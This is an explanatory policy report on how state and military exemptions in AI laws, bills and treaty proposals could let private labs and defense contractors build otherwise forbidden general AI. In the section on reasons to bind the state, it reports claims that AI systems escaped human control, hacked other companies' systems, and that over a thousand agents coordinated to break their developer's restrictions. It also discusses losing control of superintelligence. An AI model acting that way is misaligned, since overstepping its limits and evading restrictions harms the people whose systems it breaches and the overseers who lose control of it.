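# Private AI labs and defense contractors building AI under government exemptions

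## Government exemptions and the companies that build for governments

Many laws and proposals that restrict artificial intelligence (AI) exempt governments, or exempt military and national-security work regardless of who does it. Governments buy most of their advanced AI from private companies. In the United States, the suppliers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which train large general-purpose models, and Palantir, a contractor that builds other companies' models into software for the military. An exemption meant for the state can therefore also cover a company that works for the state. If the exemption is broad enough, it could let the company build AI that the rules otherwise forbid.

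No country bans general AI today, though some legislators want to. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would allow "no person or entity" to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Three other American bills would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described all three as proposals on 4 December 2026.

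There is currently no ban to evade. Existing contracts between AI companies and governments show how money, models and know-how move between them, which a future ban would have to deal with. The contracts are not evidence that any company has used this channel to break a rule.

### Tools, general AI and reasons to leave out the state

General AI here means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, often acting on its own. A tool, or narrow system, does one job, such as flagging card fraud or reading X-rays. A rule that restricts AI to tools permits narrow systems and forbids or caps general ones.

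Such a ban would leave much of the AI industry in place. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, which favours hard limits, argues against building uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence but calls for building many other forms of AI. Elsewhere, the essay proposes holding general capability to roughly the human level and predicts that an enormous AI and AI hardware industry would remain. If that is right, the companies under the ban would mostly stay in business, with their engineers and data centres, and would still have governments as customers.

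Legislators who worry about general AI still let the state have it, most often because of rivalry with other countries. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), for example, treats AI as a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military value, and points to China and Russia, where the state fuses civilian and military development. On this view, a government that denied itself general AI would be relying on its rivals to do the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because a policy choice with several reasonable answers becomes a question of survival. The companies have adopted the same language. In their submissions on the US government's AI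 Action Plan, OpenAI urged a plan to strengthen national security and Google wrote of a global competition.

Even if one accepts the argument from rivalry, it is a reason only for a government to have general AI, not for the government's supplier to sell it to anyone else.

A second reason for these exemptions is jurisdiction. An American state has limited power over the federal government, and a state legislature that ignores this risks a lawsuit. A third reason is that governments expect to control their own security work by other means. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) claims that every dual-use technology that changed the balance of state power ended up under government authority in its security uses, whether it began in public or private hands. If so, an exemption from civilian law does not necessarily leave security work unregulated, since separate rules may apply.

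Outsiders often cannot tell whether governments have separate rules for defense AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found recurring exclusions for defense and security across its sample. The survey did not count defense instruments, partly because governments frequently do not publish them, and a researcher cannot distinguish an unpublished rule from one that does not exist.

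### Models, systems and the chain of contractors

A model is a trained network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the network gives useful answers. A system is the product built around a model, with a screen for users to type into, connections to databases, controls on who may log in, and filters on what comes out. One model can be used in hundreds of systems.

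The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a transparency law for the largest AI developers, shows how a statute can draw this line. The act defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. That count includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples), so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by calling the last stage of training an adaptation. The act treats "other software" separately, so a developer is not responsible for harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

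The distinction between a system and the model inside it affects what a company may train under an exemption. If the exemption covers only the system, an agency may commission an unusual product, but the model must be one the company could lawfully have trained anyway. If the exemption covers the model, the company may train one that it would otherwise be forbidden to train.

Several parties usually stand between the training run and the official at a desk:

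- The **agency** is the government body that needs the work and pays for it.
- The **prime contractor** is the company that signs the contract with the agency.
- A **subcontractor** supplies the prime contractor and has no contract of its own with the agency for that work.
- An **integrator** builds other companies' models into a working system for the agency. It is often the prime contractor as well.
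- A **frontier lab** trains the most capable general models.

One company can fill different roles in different deals. For example, *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a direct agreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2025, and a separate route by which Anthropic's model, Claude, reaches classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Integrators have a strong position in such arrangements because they hold security clearances. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* places these cleared companies between the government's requirements and the models that meet them.

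A lab that signs directly with the Pentagon can negotiate its own terms. If its model arrives inside an integrator's platform, Tillipman points out, a commercial agreement between the lab and the integrator may govern the use instead, and the lab may have different rights and leverage. The terms also depend on the type of contract. Much of the reporting on recent military AI deals suggests that they are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The safeguards and dispute procedures in those agreements are largely whatever the two sides write down. When a law makes an exemption depend on a contract, the beneficiaries therefore draft that contract themselves, and the public may never read it.

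### Exemption by actor, by purpose and by contract

An **exemption by actor** leaves out named bodies, such as government agencies, whatever they do. California's act has something close to one. Its duties center on "catastrophic risk", roughly a risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), written for the law firm's clients, also highlights this exclusion. It is narrower than a full exemption because it removes one source of risk from the definition and leaves the developer subject to the rest of the act. The definition does not settle whether running a model for an agency counts as the government's activity or the company's.

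An **exemption by purpose** covers work done for a particular aim, such as national security, no matter who does it. The clearest example in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* is the European Union's AI Act, which excludes systems that a supplier puts on the market exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. A private company can qualify, but that depends mostly on whether it supplies the system "exclusively" for those purposes.

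An **exemption by contract** excludes work done under an agreement with a government body. For example, where California's act "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails. The developer must still comply with everything in the act that it can obey while performing the contract.

Colorado's 2024 AI act had a broader exemption than California's because it covered the work as a whole, not only the points where there is a conflict. It exempted work "under, or in connection with" a contract with the Department of Commerce, the Department of Defense or NASA, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act Cheat Sheet* (2024) notes that the exemption did not extend to AI for housing or employment decisions. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, as DLA Piper's *Colorado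 pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

### One model, two customers

A hypothetical case shows how exemptions by actor, by purpose, and by contract differ. Suppose a law bans companies from training or selling general AI, and a company wants to train one general model, adapt it for an intelligence agency, and later sell it to banks. The case can be considered with each exemption in turn as the only one in the law.

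**Training the model.** Under an exemption by actor, the agency may train a general model, but the company may not unless a court or the statute treats a supplier as part of the agency it supplies. An exemption by purpose depends on what the training is for. The company intends from the start to serve banks as well, so wording like "exclusively for national security" rules the project out. Wording without "exclusively" might allow it because of the intelligence work alone. Under an exemption by contract, the company may train the model if it already has a contract that orders the training. A contract only to adapt an existing model would not be enough, because it doesn't order the training that is otherwise forbidden.

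**Adapting it for the agency.** Next, the company fine-tunes the model on intelligence reports. The agency's own staff could do this under an exemption by actor. The exemption by purpose fits well because this version has no civilian use, and the exemption by contract fits well because the agency is buying this service. But an exemption for the adaptation is of little use if the company could not lawfully train the original model. An agency that wants the adapted version will therefore have a strong reason to argue that the exemption also covers the original training, and drafters who wrote only about "systems" may have unintentionally decided how the law treats models.

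**Delivery through an integrator.** Suppose the agency signs with an integrator and the company becomes a subcontractor. For an exemption by actor, there are now two private companies involved, and neither is the state. An exemption by purpose does not depend on the number of companies, as long as the purpose stays the same at every level of subcontracting. An exemption by contract depends on its exact wording. Colorado's phrase "in connection with" would plausibly have covered a subcontractor. California's clause concerns a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer, and a lab whose only contract is with the integrator does not clearly have one.

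**Selling it to banks.** None of the exemptions permits this sale. A bank is not an agency, ordinary lending is not national security, and the agency's contract does not cover a bank's purchase. (A determined lawyer might say that protecting the payments system is national security. An exemption by purpose is the one most open to that sort of stretching.)

If the training was lawful, the company may still hold the weights. It also has engineers who have built a general model, methods that worked, and perhaps a data centre partly funded by the agency. It could use the model in-house to design a very good fraud detector and sell the detector to the banks, which a tools-only law allows. It could also keep the model and lobby for repeal. Whether it may do these things depends on whether the ban covers possession and internal use as well as sale, and whether the law or the contract requires the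 company to hand over or delete what it built. These terms are separate from the form of the exemption.

### When an exemption becomes a loophole

Here, a loophole is an exemption that lets a company build for the state what it could not otherwise build, and keep the benefits for its own general AI work. Both conditions are necessary. A government laboratory that trains general AI on its own machines may be doing something very dangerous, but it gives no company a way around the rules. A contractor that builds a forbidden model, surrenders every copy and takes away nothing useful has not gained a way around them either, though it is hard to see how a company could give back what its staff have learned. A company that sells an agency the same model it lawfully sells to everyone does not need an exemption.

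Four questions bring out whether an exemption fits the definition.

1. **Who may build?** The answer may be the agency alone, or its prime contractor, or any subcontractor down the chain.
2. **Does the exemption cover the model or only the system?** Only an exemption that reaches the model lets a company train general AI that the law would otherwise forbid.
3. **May the product return to civil use?** Return to civil use means the sale or reuse outside government of a model, method or data that a company first built under an exemption. A ban on selling the finished model catches only part of this.
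4. **Who inspects the exempt work?** Without an inspector, the answers to the other questions are promises.

California's act shows how easily the last of these can go wrong, even in a law with real reporting duties. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The developer may black out passages in documents it has to publish to protect national security, but must keep the full text for five years. If a classified contract with a federal agency forbade the developer to tell any outside body about incidents on the agency's network, that looks like a strict conflict, and the reporting duty would give way to the contract. The agency, which is also the developer's customer, would then be the only public body in a position to know what had happened.

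## Proposed bans on general AI and whether they cover the state

Some of the best-known proposals to ban general AI would also bind governments. In a March 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and to lower the cap as training methods improved. Part of his reason for allowing no exceptions was diplomatic. If the United States acted first, China would need to see that it was giving up the technology too, rather than seeking an advantage. Under such a rule, a Pentagon contract would not allow a company to build a forbidden model, because the ban would also apply to the Pentagon.

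### Ceilings and treaties

*Keep The Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, reaches a similar result by more technical means. Aguirre proposes legal ceilings on the total computation used to train a model and on the rate of computation when a system runs. These ceilings depend on the amount of computing, regardless of who owns the machines. He also wants controls built into the chips. A government agency that bought the same chips as everyone else would then face the same ceiling unless it was issued a key, so whether the government was exempt would depend on who may hold a key.

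*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years, first through national licensing and then through a treaty. It would allow one public builder, an international laboratory called GUARD, run jointly by the member states. The exemption depends on who is building the AI, and no company could qualify. GUARD would still need chips, buildings and staff, and most of the people who know how to train large models work for the companies that the plan restricts. Staff hired from those companies might later take GUARD's methods back to them, a problem that a national exemption also raises.

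Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's act, and require monitoring of smaller runs. Each state that joined would promise not to pursue forbidden development itself and to prevent it within its jurisdiction.

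A treaty binds states first, whereas a domestic ban usually applies first to companies. But most treaties do not impose criminal penalties on their own, so each country would have to pass a statute to punish violators. A legislature could easily copy the treaty's limits into that statute using the phrase "no person may", which could bind companies fully but leave the country's own ministries bound only by the treaty.

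### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most developed American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems that show warning signs of it, and pause other advanced AI.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports two definitions of superintelligence from the bill. One covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and the other covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued before the bill was introduced had a lower threshold, requiring only that a system match human performance or be easy to modify so that it would. A general model that matches people but doesn't surpass them would therefore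 be superintelligence under the summary, but perhaps not under the bill.

The ban on systems that show warning signs may cover such a model anyway. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that it lists six "precursor" traits, which its drafters regard as possible steps towards superintelligence. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and internal use counts as deployment. The traits include being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and being able to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

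The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Stan, it would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The precursor ban applies to every "person", so whether it covers the state depends on whether that word includes federal agencies. American courts presume that it does not, unless Congress indicates otherwise. The sponsors' summary has the wider phrase "no person or entity", which might suggest that Congress meant to include agencies, but a summary is weak evidence against the words of a statute. The summary doesn't mention the armed forces, federal buyers or contractors. The penalties also suit private parties better than public ones. People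 would face up to 20 years in prison, and entities would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably the loss of their right to exist as companies, which Congress is unlikely to have intended for the Defense Department.

A company is plainly a "person" even when it works for a government agency, so the ban covers it unless it can claim the government's immunity or another clause exempts it.

### An agency that wants to buy

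If "person" excludes agencies and no other clause of the Act mentions them, the bans on funding and possession would not stop the Defense Department from paying for a forbidden model or holding its weights. But the department would have trouble finding anyone to build the model. A frontier lab that took the money would be developing a forbidden system, an integrator that installed it would be deploying one, and a cloud company that hosted the weights would possess them. The department would have to train the model with its own staff on its own machines, which would be hard because the government buys most of its advanced AI from companies.

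On this reading, the Act leaves out the state but still covers companies, which would push the government to hire engineers directly. Those engineers might hesitate, since individuals who violate the Act can face prison. An official could argue that work done under orders is the government's act rather than the individual's, but few people would want to depend on that argument. The officials running a serious in-house programme would probably ask Congress to write protection into the text.

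Agencies and companies can also be hard to tell apart. The American government owns the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories, but private contractors run them and employ their scientists. If the Energy Department trained a forbidden model at either laboratory, the contractor would arguably be the builder.

If the definition instead names federal agencies, the ban on funding would stop research grants as well as purchases, so an agency could not pay a university to automate AI research. The ban on possession would prevent an intelligence agency from keeping a stolen foreign model to study it. Even the new department would need an exception. Sanders and Casar want it to monitor systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise both the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, which would be hard if nobody could possess such systems. A narrow exception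 for testing and destruction would solve the problem. If the department hired private evaluators, the exception would also have to cover their work under contract.

Under the bans on possession and internal deployment, a company that built a general model for an intelligence agency could not keep a copy and use it in-house to design products for banks. A ban on sales alone would allow this. The company's engineers would keep what they had learned, but the Act could control what they build next.

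### Government work that has the forbidden traits

Because the bill lists precursor traits, the question of whether it covers agencies is more urgent than it would be under a ban on some future superintelligence. Reason points out that the sponsors described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research on smarter AI. If those descriptions are accurate and the ban covers what they describe, frontier labs could no longer lawfully develop, keep or run their present models. The Pentagon would lose its supply of them along with everybody else, so the bill would restrict the armed forces even if its definition of "person" excluded them.

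Some parts of the government also want these traits. Military cyber units exist partly to break into computers, and weapons laboratories design nuclear weapons. A bank's fraud detector usually needs neither ability, but a model that can't hack might be useless to a cyber unit. Agencies whose work requires a listed trait would therefore probably be the first to press for an exemption, and they could make a reasonable case for a narrow one. But the same general model often has several of the traits, so an exemption for a hacking system could let its builder train a model that also accelerates AI research, unless the exemption listed each permitted trait.

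The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, according to Reason. A contractor that delivered a model without checking it for the listed traits could therefore not safely plead ignorance. This is a problem for contractors whose customers fine-tune a model on secret data and do not tell them what the model can do afterwards.

Reports differ on whether the approval required after the pause would cover all deployment or only public deployment. Roll Call reports that firms would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before "public deployment". *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes approval before advanced systems could be deployed at all. If only public deployment requires approval, a model that goes only to a classified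 network might never need it, although the company would still have to file its plans.

Congress has no obvious need to leave out military work as California did, because a federal statute can bind federal agencies and a cabinet department can handle classified information. The Department of Artificial Intelligence could receive a classified development plan and inspect a classified data centre if its staff had clearances and the Act gave it the authority. Leaving out military work would therefore be a political choice about who should control that work.

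ABC News judged the bill unlikely to pass the outgoing, Republican-controlled Congress, and S. 5493 will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Reason reports that Casar, in an interview released on 11 November, said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. A narrower successor would have to define it, and its drafters could also specify whether agencies and their suppliers may do it. An exemption would be unusually valuable to a company because the results of the exempt work would include a better method of building AI, which is easier to transfer to civilian work than a set of weights.

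### The British bill

The British bill that Perrigo reported on is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual legislator introduced it rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill would curb AI systems that could seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It would also monitor and restrict precursors, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a global ban.

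This definition depends on what a system can do, so a defence ministry's system with the capability would meet it just as a start-up's would, whatever the ministry's intentions. But British courts presume that an act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, which includes central government departments, unless the act says so expressly or by necessary implication. The bill arguably implies this, since its purpose is to stop such systems from existing in the country, but one could also argue that a law to protect public authorities from AI was never meant to restrain them. It would be unwise for the bill to leave this question to a judge.

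British drafters have a standard way to make an act cover the state. The Environmental Protection Act 1990, for instance, binds the Crown. The Crown itself cannot be criminally liable under the act, but a court can declare its conduct unlawful, and individual public servants are subject to the act like anyone else. A similar section in a superintelligence ban would take only a few lines. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, a short outline of a closely similar bill that the group drafted with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, does not mention ministries, the armed forces or their suppliers. Being paid by the Crown does not normally make a private company part of it, so the ban would apply to a British contractor unless an exemption was added.

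### Bills that control release

Other American bills would put conditions on advanced AI without banning it outright. The earliest is S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. According to its text on congress.wiki, the bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, and "no person may deploy" an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

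The bill's wording about commerce affects whether it covers government work. The duty would plausibly apply to a lab that sells access to the Pentagon, since that is commerce by any ordinary meaning. It may not apply to an agency that trains a model and runs it for its own staff, because the agency isn't selling anything. The bill would also ask the Energy Department for long-term oversight options, including nationalization. If the state took over the builder, a private company could no longer use a state exemption. The Energy Department is an odd choice of evaluator, however, because it also runs the nuclear-weapons laboratories and could want the most capable models for itself.

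Hashim and colleagues describe three newer proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would place its regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

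How a bill like MONITOR would affect a supplier to the state depends largely on the meaning of "release." If the term includes delivery to a government customer, the regulator would see the model before the Pentagon got it. If it covers only release to the public, a lab could train a model and give it to an agency without ever applying to the regulator. The evaluators in the SAFE AI draft would be harder to avoid because they would be on site during training. However, they would need clearances for classified work, and a company could cite the customer's secrecy to keep them away from the parts of the project where they would be most useful. A Commerce Department regulator would also have to be willing to block a model that the Defense Department wanted, which would be difficult for a new office.

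A separate House draft uses similar categories. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists definitions for "frontier developer", "large frontier developer" and "independent verification organization". In any bill built on such categories, the definition of a developer determines whether an agency that trains its own model has duties under it, and which company has those duties when a lab trains the model and an integrator modifies it for the military.

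None of the three newer proposals would override stronger state laws. California's rule that a federal contract prevails over conflicting state requirements would therefore stay in force, and a new federal duty on developers would not by itself remove that exception.

### Bills that restrict the military and leave development alone

Several Democrats have instead sought to restrict the military's use of AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would write two existing Defense Department guidelines into law, according to NBC News reporting in Townhall's *Lawmaker Introduces Measure to Restrict Military Artificial Intelligence Tech* (2026). AI could not decide on its own to kill a target, and the military could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans. The bill would also ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

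Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, or HALO Act, is more procedural. It would require a human commander to have the final say over any course of action by an autonomous weapon, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. The bill would also require the military to keep detailed records of how it made decisions and selected targets, and it would protect whistleblowers.

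These bills bind the state directly, which the superintelligence ban may fail to do, but they restrict only what the military does with AI. Neither bill's limits on weapons and surveillance would stop a frontier lab from training a model as general as it liked and selling it to both the Pentagon and a bank. Restricting military use is the right approach for anyone worried about autonomous killing, but it does very little about a company that builds general AI for the state and keeps the benefits.

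Schiff's MONITOR bill would control what companies release, and his HALO bill would control what commanders do with weapons. If "release" has its narrow meaning, both bills could fail to cover a general model that a company trained for an intelligence agency, never released to the public and never connected to a weapon. Such a model might write software, analyse intercepted messages or do AI research. HALO's record-keeping would help little, because the records concern military decisions and targets. Whistleblower protection might help more if it covered a contractor's engineers as well as people in uniform.

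The proposals differ so much in form that it helps to compare them by whom they bind.

| Proposal | Binds | Leaves out | Open question for agencies and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | Everyone, including governments and militaries | Nobody | A call for action, with no legal definitions |
| *Keep The Future Human* | Anyone above a ceiling on computation | Computing below the ceiling | Who could authorise an exception in the chips |
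| *A Narrow Path* | States and companies | GUARD, the joint laboratory | What GUARD's staff and suppliers may take home |
| MIRI's draft treaty | States, for themselves and their jurisdictions | Training below its limits | How each national statute would bind agencies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Every "person", so companies and individuals | Nobody, in Sanders and Casar's summary | Whether "person" includes an agency |
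| UK bill | Developers of systems with the banned capability | Nobody, in ControlAI's outline | Whether it binds the Crown |
| S. 2938 | Developers, and persons who deploy in commerce | Use outside commerce | Whether an agency's own model is in commerce |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Developers of advanced models | Depends on each bill's definitions | Whether delivery to an agency is a release |
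| AI Guardrails Act | The Defense Department | Development by companies | What a supplier must do to prevent forbidden uses |
| HALO Act | Military commanders | Development by companies | Whether contractors' staff can blow the whistle |

### Reasons to bind the state or to exempt it

The sponsors of the American ban give two arguments, which support different answers on whether it should cover the state. One is about who holds the power. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes him as saying that the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Someone persuaded only by that argument could accept general AI under government control. But the government's suppliers are largely the same companies, so an exemption that covered contractors would return the work to the people Sanders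 wants to take it from.

The other argument, about control, applies to any owner. In the same announcement, Casar calls for a ban on AI systems "too powerful to control". The announcement says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also says more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. The Associated Press report on ABC News quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill and speaks only for himself. He considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. If a system's makers cannot control it, government ownership does not make it safer. A defender of an exemption could reply that a classified network is better isolated than a company's office, which is a fair point about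 some accidents. But the same companies supply the models, and isolation becomes harder to maintain once the agency wants the model to operate its other systems.

One argument against including the Pentagon in a ban is rivalry with China. Roll Call reports that President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead over China. Someone who believes that would see a ban covering the Pentagon as choosing to lose. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the sympathetic Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

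The two sides disagree mainly about whether a government could keep superintelligence under control after building it first. An exempt programme might bring a decisive advantage if it could, but otherwise the exemption would only change where control is lost. Aguirre argues in *Keep The Future Human* that a government could not keep control, and that superintelligence would absorb power rather than give it to whoever built it. The reported incidents give his view some support, though they involve systems well short of superintelligence.

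A military exemption also raises a practical problem, however this question is settled. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, and Steinhauser has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the two. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Each side would want to know what AI the other's armed forces were training. If the American ban exempted military contractors, China could inspect every civilian data centre in the United States and still learn nothing about the work it feared most. Americans would have the same problem if China exempted its own contractors. Neither government would have much reason to keep to an agreement if inspectors could not enter contractors' classified sites.

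## What enacted AI laws exempt, and for whom

Several AI laws that are in force or due to take effect make exceptions for government work. None of them bans general AI, so an exemption today mostly spares a company reporting, testing or documentation duties. But legislators often copy existing wording, so a future ban could easily include an exemption taken from EU or California law.

The European Union's AI Act matters most here because its exclusion expressly covers private companies. The Act prohibits a short list of practices, sets conditions for "high-risk" systems such as those that sort job applicants, and places separate duties on companies that sell general-purpose models. EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay its implementation (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

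### The wording of the EU exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which appears in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". Recital 24 of the Act's preamble, available as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, explains these phrases. A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles.

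"Exclusively" is a strict condition for sellers. Under Recital 24, a system sold for both military and civil purposes falls under the Act. There is no minimum share of civil sales, so a product that earns nearly all its money from armies still has to comply if the company also markets it to airports. A frontier lab's main product would rarely qualify for the exemption, because the lab's business depends on selling the same general model to many kinds of customer.

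Because of the phrase "where and in so far", the exclusion depends on the activity rather than the product. Suppose a lab sells an assistant to hospitals and to a defense ministry. The lab must comply as the seller because it sells for both purposes. The ministry has no duties as a user because Recital 24 leaves military bodies free to use such a system for military work. The same is true of a ministry that buys an ordinary civil product and modifies it. In both cases the exclusion benefits the ministry, and the lab benefits only by having a customer with fewer legal obligations.

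Under Recital 24, "regardless of the type of entity" includes private bodies. A prime contractor, a subcontractor and an integrator can therefore all be outside the Act on the same project if each one's own activity is exclusively military. Article 2(3) also exempts a system that a company runs outside the EU when only the output enters the EU and that output serves exclusively military, defense or national-security purposes. For example, an American contractor could run a system in Virginia and send its analysis to a European intelligence service under this exemption.

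The exclusion covers the Act's outright prohibitions as well as its paperwork. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper that several digital-rights groups endorsed during the negotiations, warned that prohibited systems could return under the heading of national security. For example, the Act forbids selling a system that builds a facial-recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. A company could sell one to an intelligence service without breaking the Act, though it might break other laws. This is the closest that current EU law comes to letting a company supply the state with something it may supply to nobody else. (The product in question is a tool, however, and a rather narrow one.)

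The Act does not define "national security". In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice described it as protecting the essential functions of the state from activities that could seriously destabilise the state, such as terrorism. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines public security in very similar terms, although the Act applies to public-security work such as policing. The court distinguishes the two by how serious the threat is and whether it is present or foreseeable. A company can't easily apply that test while building a product, because it doesn't yet know which threats its customer will face. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law cited the spyware Pegasus as a warning. Its maker, NSO Group, nominally sold it for national security, but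 customers allegedly also used it for ordinary law enforcement.

### When a military system returns to civil use

Under Recital 24, if anyone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act, and whoever makes the new use must ensure that it complies. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police, the police must ensure compliance, although they did not build the system and may have no records of how the contractor trained it. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that such a system would probably count as high-risk and need a CE marking, the label that shows conformity with EU rules. They ask what would guarantee compliance but do not answer.

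A company that wants to sell its military system to civilian customers must comply with the Act from the moment it markets the system for civilian use. This timing works under the present Act because the company could lawfully have trained the model anyway. If the law banned training general AI, compliance at that point would come too late, since the company would already have done the forbidden training under the exclusion.

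The company might instead keep the system and use it in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers such use, but sets out one reading on which it does, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. On that reading, a contractor that used its military system to design products for banks would lose the military exclusion. It could try the Act's separate exclusion for systems and models specifically developed for the sole purpose of scientific research, but a system built for an army would not qualify.

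Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies would build AI solely for national security to avoid the Act. A developer serving both civilian and national security customers would need a compliant version and a non-compliant one, and the non-compliant version might not be profitable. This argument is reasonable for ordinary software but less convincing for a large model whose training a ministry pays for. A company also does not strictly need two versions, since it may sell the compliant one to everybody.

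### Whether the exclusion covers the model

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and doesn't mention models. Elsewhere, Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the market, and its exclusions for scientific research and for development before sale both cover "AI systems or AI models". The drafters evidently named models where they meant to exclude them. The natural reading is that a contractor can sell a military system outside the Act, while the lab that supplies the model must still meet the Act's duties on models.

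Those duties include documenting the model. For the most capable models, they also include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" over the model's whole life, which Pistillo notes can include the period before sale. If a lab already sells the model to the public, the military exclusion does not remove these duties, whatever the army does with the model.

A general model that a lab trains only for a defense ministry is a harder case. The ministry could rely on the opening words of Article 2(3), which protect the member states' powers over national security "in any event", including when a state entrusts the work to another entity. These words limit the whole Act, including its rules on models. If the European Commission, which enforces those rules, demanded technical records of a secret military model, the ministry could argue that the demand interfered with its powers. This is a good argument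 if a member state ordered the model, but it would not help a lab that trained one for a non-EU army or in the hope of finding a buyer, because no member state would have entrusted the lab with the work.

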